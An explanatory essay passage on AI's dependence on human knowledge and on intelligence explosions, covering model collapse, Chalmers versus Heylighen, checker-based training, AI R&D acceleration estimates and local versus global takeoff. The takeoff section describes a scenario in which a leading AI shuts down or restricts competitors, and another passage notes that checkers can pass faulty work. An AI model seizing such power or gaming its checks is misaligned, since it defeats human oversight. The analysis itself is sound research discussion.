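The effect on contributions is clearer at Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. In a 2024 paper, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, since ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. They estimated that posting on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to the other sites within six months of ChatGPT's release. Experienced users cut back as well as beginners, so the site lost more than its easiest questions.

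The decline has since gone much further. Stack Overflow's public counts show that by the end of 2025 programmers were posting fewer than a tenth as many questions a month as at the site's peak. The decline began before ChatGPT existed, so AI did not cause all of it.

When a programmer gets an answer on Stack Overflow, anyone can find it later, including the companies that train language models. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so other programmers can't look them up, though the company that runs the chatbot may learn from them.

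Not every community has shrunk. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which AI Overviews increased both the number of comments on Reddit and the number of commenters. Google's summaries often link to Reddit, and people also go there for conversation, which a summary doesn't replace.

### Why sites don't leave

Until 2026, publishers who were losing readers to AI summaries could withdraw their work from them only by giving up some of their ordinary search traffic. After an order from the British competition authority, Google added a setting that removes a site from AI Overviews without affecting its ranking, and on 31 August it made the setting available to every website worldwide.

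Liu looked for sites that used the setting. Only a site's owner can see it, so he searched for sites that still ranked in Google's top ten but no longer appeared as sources in the summaries. He concentrated on about 22,000 sites that already blocked AI companies from collecting their text. A week after the change, Google was still citing more than 99.5% of those with enough records to check, and by mid-November there was no sign that more had opted out. One company that announced it had opted out did disappear from the summaries, which suggests the method works.

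A site that leaves the AI summaries gives up the few clicks they send it, and Google can cite a competitor instead. Liu points out that publishers could still be worse off as a group, because the summary answers the question whether or not any one of them takes part. So publishers' decision to stay is poor evidence that the arrangement pays for the work of writing. Google does pay about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer, the trade press reported in September 2026.

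### Model collapse

If people write less and AI systems write more, future models will learn increasingly from the output of earlier ones. Under some conditions this causes model collapse, in which each generation loses some of the variety in the original text. Suppose one text in 100 mentions a certain rare disease. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 100 new texts, which are the only training material for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn about it. If each new model repeats this process, the chance that the disease has vanished after ten generations is about 84%.

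In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the model degraded much less.

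In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed the effect of keeping earlier data, using a simple statistical model that fits a line to data. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the added error grows with every round. If the output joins the earlier data instead, the newest batch is half of the total in the second round, a third in the third, and so on. Its contribution to the squared error shrinks to 1/4, then 1/9, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

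| Generation | Error if new data replace the old | Error if all data stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

Experiments with small language models and image generators agreed with the calculation. A complete collapse seems unlikely, since companies have good reason to keep the text they collected before chatbots became common. But old text contains only what people knew when they wrote it. A programmer with a question about software released last month needs an answer that a person or a machine has worked out since the release.

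### When good answers discourage new ones

Some economists think people may stop doing this work because AI answers are good. For example, a programmer with no other help might spend two hours investigating a fault and posting the solution because this saves her three hours. A thousand strangers later benefit from her post. If a chatbot can solve four-fifths of such problems, her expected saving falls to 0.6 hours, which no longer justifies two hours of work, even though the strangers would have benefited too. Her choice is sensible, but the public stock of solutions stops growing.

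Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar developed a model of this kind in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). They assume that good decisions need both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation, and that each kind makes the other more useful. People who study their own situation also add a little to general knowledge, but get no reward for doing so. AI advice about their situation replaces some of that study. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own effort, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though the advice remains good. In this model, people are best off with moderately accurate AI, and better ways of pooling what they learn always help.

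Boaz Taitler and Omer Ben-Porat reached a related result in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (2025). They assume that a forum like Stack Overflow becomes more useful as more people take part, so everyone who switches to a chatbot makes the forum slightly worse for those who remain. In some cases all the users would be better off without the chatbot, just as a new road can lengthen every driver's journey.

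These models show that a collapse is possible under their assumptions, but do not estimate how likely it is. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow fits the models, but the growth in discussion on Reddit does not. The most doubtful assumption in Acemoglu and colleagues' model is that general knowledge comes only from human effort. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that people and AI systems may already be jointly producing the kind of data from which AI could build up a culture of its own.

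Human communities may not welcome such contributions. One of Lewis's examples is an AI agent called Tom, which wrote Wikipedia articles citing sources that readers could check. The editors asked whether a person was behind it and then blocked it.

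## Could a designed machine pass human intelligence without the network?

Language models took most of their knowledge from people, but a machine that starts out this way might later manage without them. The philosopher David Chalmers has set out in detail why such a machine might go on to build ever more intelligent successors. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

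1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades. Each premise assumes that no war, shortage of resources, decision not to go on or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He supports the second by pointing out that people can usually improve a method like machine learning once it works. He bases the third on Good's idea that a better designer builds an even better one, and on the proportionality thesis, his own claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase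 in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 25th improvement brings the total to about 11 times the original and the 50th to about 117 times. But Chalmers admits that the thesis may fail. Each increase might be only half the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), and the total gain would then never exceed about 21%. He considers this perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but doubts that it applies. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

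The argument for an intelligence explosion applies to any ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability, so intelligence need not be a single quantity. Chalmers's example is programming. An explosion in programming ability would matter to everyone else only if it also increased other abilities, such as solving scientific problems.

The argument also covers people with tools, because Chalmers counts "technologically extended minds" as artificial. But he expects the brain's speed and structure to limit anything with a biological core, so enhanced people would be "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion". When Robin Hanson objected that rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway, Chalmers replied in 2012 that both are too slow. At three points per decade, IQ scores would rise by only 90 points in 300 years.

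### A brain in a vat

Francis Heylighen, who locates intelligence in the "global brain" of people and machines together, rejected the argument in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). His main objections were that intelligence develops through rich contact with the world, which a program in a box lacks, and that an AI system gets its knowledge from people instead of acquiring its own. He also argued that programmers cannot simply write values into a machine, and that a closed process of self-improvement tends to stabilize instead of exploding.

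Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can supply them, for example by giving an AI a robot body and other intelligent systems for company. He gave the same answer about values. Heylighen thought a machine would lack values because they require a rich environment, so his objection doesn't apply to a machine that has one. This is a good answer to the claim that no machine could be superintelligent, but it concedes to Heylighen that a machine that needs a body, a culture and companions is no longer a brain in a vat.

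Unlike the first three, the fourth objection is about the mathematics of repetition. Heylighen's example is to enter 100 on a calculator and keep pressing the square root key. The display shows 10, then 3.16, 1.78 and 1.33, and gets ever closer to 1. Mathematicians call 1 a fixed point of this operation because taking its square root leaves it unchanged.

Starting below 1 illustrates improvement better because the numbers then rise. The table also shows the result of squaring the number each time instead.

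| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 100 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.78 | 1.33 |
| Square root | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Squaring | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.46 | 2.14 | 4.59 |

Squaring also has a fixed point at 1, but repeatedly squaring a number slightly above 1 moves it further away. Near 1, taking the square root roughly halves the distance to the fixed point, and squaring roughly doubles it. These factors, 0.5 and 2, play the same role as *k*. Both processes are closed, since nothing enters from outside after the first number, but repeated square roots settle at 1 while repeated squaring grows without limit. The square root example proves that a closed process can settle, but to show that self-improvement would settle, Heylighen also has to assume that it resembles taking square roots.

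His second example, which is closer to engineering, is a compiler that optimises itself. Its speed might increase by a factor of 2 in the first round, 1.3 in the second and 1.1 in the third, making it 2.86 times as fast overall. If the gains keep shrinking at about the same rate, it will end up about 3 times as fast as it started. Yudkowsky used a compiler to make the same point, and both are right about compilers. But a compiler has a narrow job and cannot study a new kind of computer or invent a different programming language, as a machine with a researcher's abilities could.

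Another contributor to the 2012 discussion, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, also objected that ever smaller gains would reach a limit. Chalmers pointed out that his own argument requires each system to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. This answers the logical objection, but it relies on the proportionality thesis, which assumes that real systems would keep achieving such gains.

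Even if a process settles, it may settle far above human ability. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no records of human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Heylighen could fairly reply that Go is a very narrow domain with perfectly clear rules. But the square root example doesn't show where the fixed point of a more general machine would be.

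### Learning from a checker

AlphaGo Zero could improve without human teachers because the rules of Go determine who has won. Companies now train language models in a similar way on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and two of them pass. Each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0, so the average is 0.125. A common training method subtracts this average from each score, which gives the two successful attempts +0.875 and the 14 failures −0.125. The training software then adjusts the model so that the steps in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely. Repeating this over many problems strengthens ways of working that tend to succeed.

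People still choose the problems and write the checker, but nobody has to know how to solve the problems. Unlike next-word prediction, which rewards a model for writing what a person wrote, this kind of training rewards any attempt that passes the checker, so the model can learn a trick that no author ever wrote down.

This method also has limits. If all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the problems must be neither too hard nor too easy. The checker can also be wrong, since a program may pass every test and still contain the fault the tests were supposed to catch. Many important questions, such as whether a new school policy is a good idea, have no automatic checker.

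### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics suits machines particularly well because software can check a whole proof. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced mathematical results that no person had found. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covers an October result that human experts have since worked through.

This result and the full Riemann hypothesis both concern the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2. Their real parts were already known to be between 0 and 1. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis is only that these real parts stay at least some fixed distance below 1. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the full hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far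 the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had discovered with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for mathematical arguments that a computer can check, rather than an ordinary paper. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

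Nobody could read all of it in a day, but the volunteers who develop Lean and its library, Mathlib, did not have to. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified the proof the next day after checking four things:

1. The statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts had already examined carefully, says what mathematicians mean by it.
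2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Every step is valid, according to Lean's own checker and several others in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept an invalid proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checks on an exported copy, where any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

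No person supplied this knowledge. The result was also a fairer test than many earlier ones, because people had named the problem in advance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who points out that one could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. He adds that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

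The machine had human help with the proof. Alpöge is a serious mathematician, and the code depends directly on Mathlib, which many people built over several years. Mathematicians still have to extract the new ideas from 17 million lines. But web search needs people to have already written the answer, while here they supplied the question, the definitions and the rules of proof.

### How Heylighen's objections have fared

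Heylighen was right that machines would take their knowledge from people. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses a language and definitions that people created. Chalmers did not foresee this route very clearly either. In 2010 he thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

Heylighen was also partly right about values. Companies mostly train values into language models with examples and ratings, which ultimately come from people, instead of programming them as rules. But models can pursue a goal that people give them in a sentence, such as proving a theorem, without having acquired values through life in the world.

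Heylighen's argument that a machine needs direct contact with the world no longer holds for mathematics. A model with no body can now help to answer a question that mathematicians had failed to answer since 1859. The model may have learned what "slippery" means through indirect contact, from the writing of people who do have bodies, but mathematics needs little such contact, and a checker can provide feedback without it. Heylighen's objection remains more plausible for work like nursing or running a laboratory, where a machine has to find out what happens when it acts.

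Heylighen's first and second objections also fail to distinguish two kinds of dependence. A machine could learn from people once, as a student does, or it could need a constant supply of new knowledge from them. He showed convincingly that an AI would need to learn from people at first, but training on checkable tasks has weakened the case that it will always need more knowledge from them.

### How much AI research does AI do?

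An intelligence explosion depends most on whether machines can improve machines. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". Parts of AI research are easy to test. If a model rewrites training software, a computer can measure whether the new version is faster. It is much harder to test whether a research direction will still look promising in two years.

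Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a similar division. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Its model could work out how to solve a loosely specified engineering problem once a person had set the goal, and could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified research experiment. In March 2024, Anthropic's models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, they could complete tasks that take a person 12 hours. But no AI system could yet design and develop its own successor without people.

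More code does not necessarily mean more progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's main estimate, that scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

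The difference between eight times the code and about twice the progress makes sense if programming is only part of the work. If it once took 57% of the time and now goes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job goes twice as fast. (The two figures cover different periods, so this is only an illustration.)

METR's team guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI assistance added about 0.7 times the earlier pace (0.9 × 0.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

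These figures are uncertain. Different ways of analysing the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where we would expect AI to do best. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

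Tests of AI abilities are becoming less useful as they become more important. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR's staff agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but wrote in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

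METR's team saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) extrapolates from this that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He calls the extrapolation naive and allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. One doubling of the pace is good evidence that the loop exists and is no longer weak. It doesn't establish that *k* is above 1, which would require the models produced by the faster research to raise the pace again by at least as much.

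### Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that they would keep doing so for long. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that machines may reach human-level intelligence. He objects to the idea that they will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, for five reasons:

1. Such rapid and sustained growth would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
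2. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. One part of a process that resists improvement can hold back the rest.
4. Growth runs into physical limits, such as energy, money and the size of atoms.
5. Large increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in performance.

Thorstad uses world population to warn against extrapolating from past growth. Population once seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. To show that research gets harder as a field advances, he adds medicine to the familiar example of chip research. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, compared with fewer than one in the 2000s. He argues that AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty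 comes from the subject rather than the researchers.

The third objection resembles Yudkowsky's point about Engelbart's tools, that the work they cannot speed up limits overall progress. The objection is compatible with what METR's team found, because they looked for obstacles over one year, while Thorstad is talking about growth through many generations of machines. An obstacle that hardly matters at twice the old pace could become the main limit at 20 times that pace.

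Thorstad's fifth objection is weaker. He cites research showing that the computing power applied to chess and Go grew exponentially while the programs' ratings rose only linearly. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and 800 points means about 100 to 1, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. He invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that keeps growing exponentially. The length of task that models can complete, which grew 180-fold in two years, is now a reasonable candidate, although nobody would say the models became 180 times more intelligent.

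Thorstad also rejects the example of Turing. It comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and a single case cannot show that large returns will continue. Using it also conflates intelligence with the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design one. Both points seem right. They leave Chalmers with little evidence for the proportionality thesis, but they don't show that it is false.

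In Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, a system's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how much effort a given improvement takes. If effort and recalcitrance both double, the rate stays the same, so an explosion requires effort to grow faster than recalcitrance for a long time. One of Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance is that a machine trained on a small collection of text could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts this but thinks it has limited implications. Language models have since made much of that one-time gain.

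### Software, chip technology and chip production

Whether effort can grow faster than recalcitrance depends partly on what the machines are improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that differ in how much they need from the rest of the economy.

| Loop | What AI systems would improve | What they would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and ways of using models | Existing chips, electricity and good tests |
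| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the machines that make them | Factories able to produce the new designs |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Mines, power stations, building sites, and workers or robots |

The software loop could run inside one company. Suppose its chips can run 1,000 AI researchers, and after a year the researchers find a way to halve the computing power each one needs. The same chips can now run 2,000. The next halving will also take a year if it requires twice as much work. If it requires less than that, it will come sooner, and the one after that sooner still. Ideas can therefore get harder to find without stopping the acceleration. If each halving takes 14% more work than the last, which is roughly how quickly chip research got harder, the second would take about seven months and the third about four.

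But researchers also have to test their ideas, and 2,000 of them would be sharing the same chips. If half of the first year went on experiments that cannot run any faster, no later halving could take less than six months. The models would keep improving exponentially, but the pace would stop increasing. Better software might also reduce the computing that experiments need, so the six-month limit could fall. The largest uncertainty about this loop is probably how far researchers can substitute thinking for experiments.

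More or better chips would ease the shortage, but the feedback loops for designing and making chips are slower than the one for software. A new program can be on every machine in a company within minutes, while a new chip design has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. An AI company also depends on other firms for this work. One company may design a chip, another manufacture it, and a third supply the equipment, each with its own suppliers.

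A designed machine could stop needing people's writing long before it stopped needing their work. To run the production loop without people, AI systems would have to control robots that mine, build and repair at least as well as today's workers. They would also have to learn from the results of acting on the physical world, as Heylighen said they must, because they can't use a proof checker to find out whether a factory will work.

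## Would an intelligence explosion produce one mind or many?

A lead in software might be enough for one AI company to leave the rest of the world behind, even if it depends on other firms for its chips and factories, because its rivals depend on many of the same firms. In 2013 Yudkowsky approached the question through a puzzle about nations. If knowledge helps people gain more knowledge, the country that knows the most should keep pulling further ahead, yet no country has.

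His explanation is that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what other countries had already learned. Hominids, the branch of apes that led to humans, could not pass the genes that made them cleverer to chimpanzees, who therefore fell further behind. If genes had passed easily between the species, hominids might have improved just as quickly without gaining much of a lead. Whether anyone wins therefore depends on how quickly others can copy the improvements, as well as on the strength of the feedback loop.

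### Two extremes

Yudkowsky describes two extreme forms of "takeoff", the period of very rapid growth. In the extremely local form, a few secretive projects build AI systems so different that none can use another's improvements. One project finds a basic algorithm that raises its multiplier *k* above 1. Its AI can spread to more hardware while still pursuing a single set of goals. Progress is fastest near the end, so a seven-day lead becomes a large gap in capability, and the leading AI can shut down or restrict any competitor.

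In the extremely global takeoff, many projects have similar systems and trade improvements freely. An AI that discovers something gains more by selling it than by keeping it, just as Stephen King gains more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it. Very large AIs split into parts with separate goals because too little information can pass between them. The AI economy as a whole grows very fast, but no project has an intelligence explosion on its own.

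| Condition | Favours one project | Favours many |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing of improvements | Difficult, because systems differ | Easy, because systems are alike |
| Secrecy | Leaders publish little | Leaders sell or publish most discoveries |
| Leading projects | Few | Many |
| Returns on improvement | So large that a short lead is decisive | Small enough for others to catch up |

These conditions can favor different outcomes, but Yudkowsky thinks large enough returns would override the others. Suppose a simple trick gave its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds. A rival would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars.

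The same effect appears in a less extreme calculation, in which the abilities of two projects grow along the same exponential curve, with one always 90 days behind the other.

| Time in which ability doubles | Leader's ability ÷ follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 2 |
| 30 days | 8 |
| 7 days | About 7,400 |

The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a lag that hardly matters today could become decisive if progress sped up but copying did not.

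In 2013 Yudkowsky leaned towards the local outcome, mainly because he expected very large returns. The variety of AI designs at the time also influenced him a little. But Robin Hanson's arguments, and the faster progress chess programmers had made by sharing code, persuaded him that the distributed outcome was "not completely unthinkable".

### Hanson's case for many

In a 2008 exchange of posts with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that the variety of AI designs was temporary. A new technology usually starts in many incompatible forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. Once companies have to sell working products, they settle on shared standards and can use one another's improvements. Companies that stick with unusual designs tend to fall behind.

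Hanson also distinguished an AI system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the many small pieces it has accumulated. If most progress comes from content, a project that shares content will usually beat one that starts from scratch. Even twenty deep architectural insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it only about a million times as effective (2²⁰). He thought this "nowhere near enough" for the takeover that Yudkowsky feared, and saw no evidence that such insights came in quick succession. According to AI Impacts, he could change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

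Hanson also appealed to history. The form of life we belong to seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, concludes that Hanson did a little better overall and was right on the points most relevant here. Most leading AI systems now use the same kind of neural network, the transformer, so an improvement to one often helps with others. Researchers can sometimes average the internal numbers of two related models and get a sensible mixture. Hanson also put more weight on computing power, while Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's.

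Yudkowsky's view of Cyc, a vast database of facts that people had entered by hand, has held up better than Hanson's. Hanson admired Cyc and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture". Companies now begin training language models in roughly that way. But the raw data consist mostly of human writing, so Hanson was right that AI would have to inherit a lot of content from people.

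Hanson's argument is also aimed at a specific scenario, in which a small team and its AI start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" (a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Today's leading AI companies are enormous. If one of them pulled away from the others, Hanson would have been right to doubt that a small team could win, and Yudkowsky would have been right that a single project could.

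### The AI industry in 2026

The clearest evidence about sharing comes from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and run. The leading American companies keep those numbers private for their best models, so the time an open model takes to match an earlier private one roughly measures how fast ability spreads. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

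Other estimates are longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software. A British government institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

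So AI improvements spread more like knowledge between nations than like genes between species. But the comparisons cover only released models, and a company's unreleased model may be further ahead. The lag may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

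AI companies keep much of their work secret, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show, but they can't hide everything. A company that sells access to a model reveals what the model can do, and others can use the model's answers to train their own.

The number of leading projects depends on whether a lag of a few months matters. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese developers. The industry has dozens of contenders if the lag doesn't matter, but there may be only three if it does.

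The remaining condition, the size of the returns, is the least certain. In August 2026 leading AI developers were saying that machines were beginning to speed up their own development, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled partly supports them, but a doubled pace is far from enough to make a three-month lead decisive. The industry currently looks more like Hanson's picture, though that could change if returns rise much faster than rivals can copy.

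Progress on protein folding had elements of both pictures. Yudkowsky used predicting the shape of proteins as an example of a problem that one AI might solve suddenly, or that many might solve together in small steps. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold improved greatly on earlier results and was well ahead of every competitor. Within about eight months, an academic team had built a program that came close, and DeepMind had published its own code. But AlphaFold could not use its success to improve itself, so the case shows how fast a discovery can spread without showing what a self-improving AI would do with a head start.

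### A society of people and agents

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further than Hanson and reject the idea of a single dominant mind. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of social unit. Language let each generation build on the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions outlast and outthink their members. They write that a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so the system was in effect more intelligent than he was.

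They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions. They call a team of people and machines a "centaur". One person might direct many agents, or one agent might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each a part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same.

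This partly challenges how researchers define intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* notes that many definitions of general AI treat intelligence as something a single system has, and that most tests examine each system working alone. In *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) use the example of plane crash survivors on a desert island to show what this leaves out. A high IQ or a united group may help a survivor get home, but it also helps to be able to work with the others when they want to leave and to act alone if they decide to stay. Tests that score only separate individuals or only the group miss this ability.

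Designers of AI teams have often wanted agents with limited abilities. Bingley and colleagues quote a researcher who says the designers of swarms, which are large groups of simple agents, may even want the agents to be "myopic, mute, senile and rather stupid". Language models make a different kind of team possible because each member can plan, argue and change roles.

The criticism of existing tests seems right, but it doesn't show that a society of agents will outperform the best single system. The historical argument is also weaker than it looks. Evans and colleagues write that primates' intelligence increased with the size of their social groups, but researchers usually support that claim by comparing group size with brain size, so brains were changing too. For most of recorded history, people could improve their institutions much more easily than their brains, so it is unsurprising that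 progress came from institutions. An AI company can change both its models and how they work together.

### Debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues support their view with an experiment that two of them helped run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary language models. They used another model to identify signs of conversation in the reasoning, such as questions followed by answers, changes of perspective and disagreement.

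DeepSeek-R1's text was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective, even after controlling for length. On one chemistry problem, its reasoning broke off with an objection that a molecule was not benzene, while the ordinary model went straight on to a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 to test whether this style causes better reasoning. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved 1,024 number puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the model has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example by (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, but fell to 23.8% when they suppressed the pattern instead.

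Such a large effect need not mean that the model contains a society. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational patterns helped only about four percentage points more than strengthening other patterns, so most of the gain came from something particular to surprise. The model that kept writing "Oh!" also checked its work more often, which may explain the gain. Kim and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits, but that estimate depends on how well the judge counted them.

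The researchers also trained a small model on number puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%, and it generated more questions and objections to its own reasoning, although neither was rewarded. Models first trained on examples of dialogue learned faster than models first trained on monologue. After 40 rounds, one model scored 38% with dialogue and 28% with monologue. Another scored 40% with dialogue and 18% with monologue after 150 rounds. However, a version of the first model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

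All this training involved small models and simple tasks. The judge is another weak point. Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. So it can usually tell real speakers apart, but it might also find several speakers where there is only one, such as a person working alone who mutters "no, that can't be right."

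Evans and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage. Kim and colleagues are more careful and take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining such a discussion.

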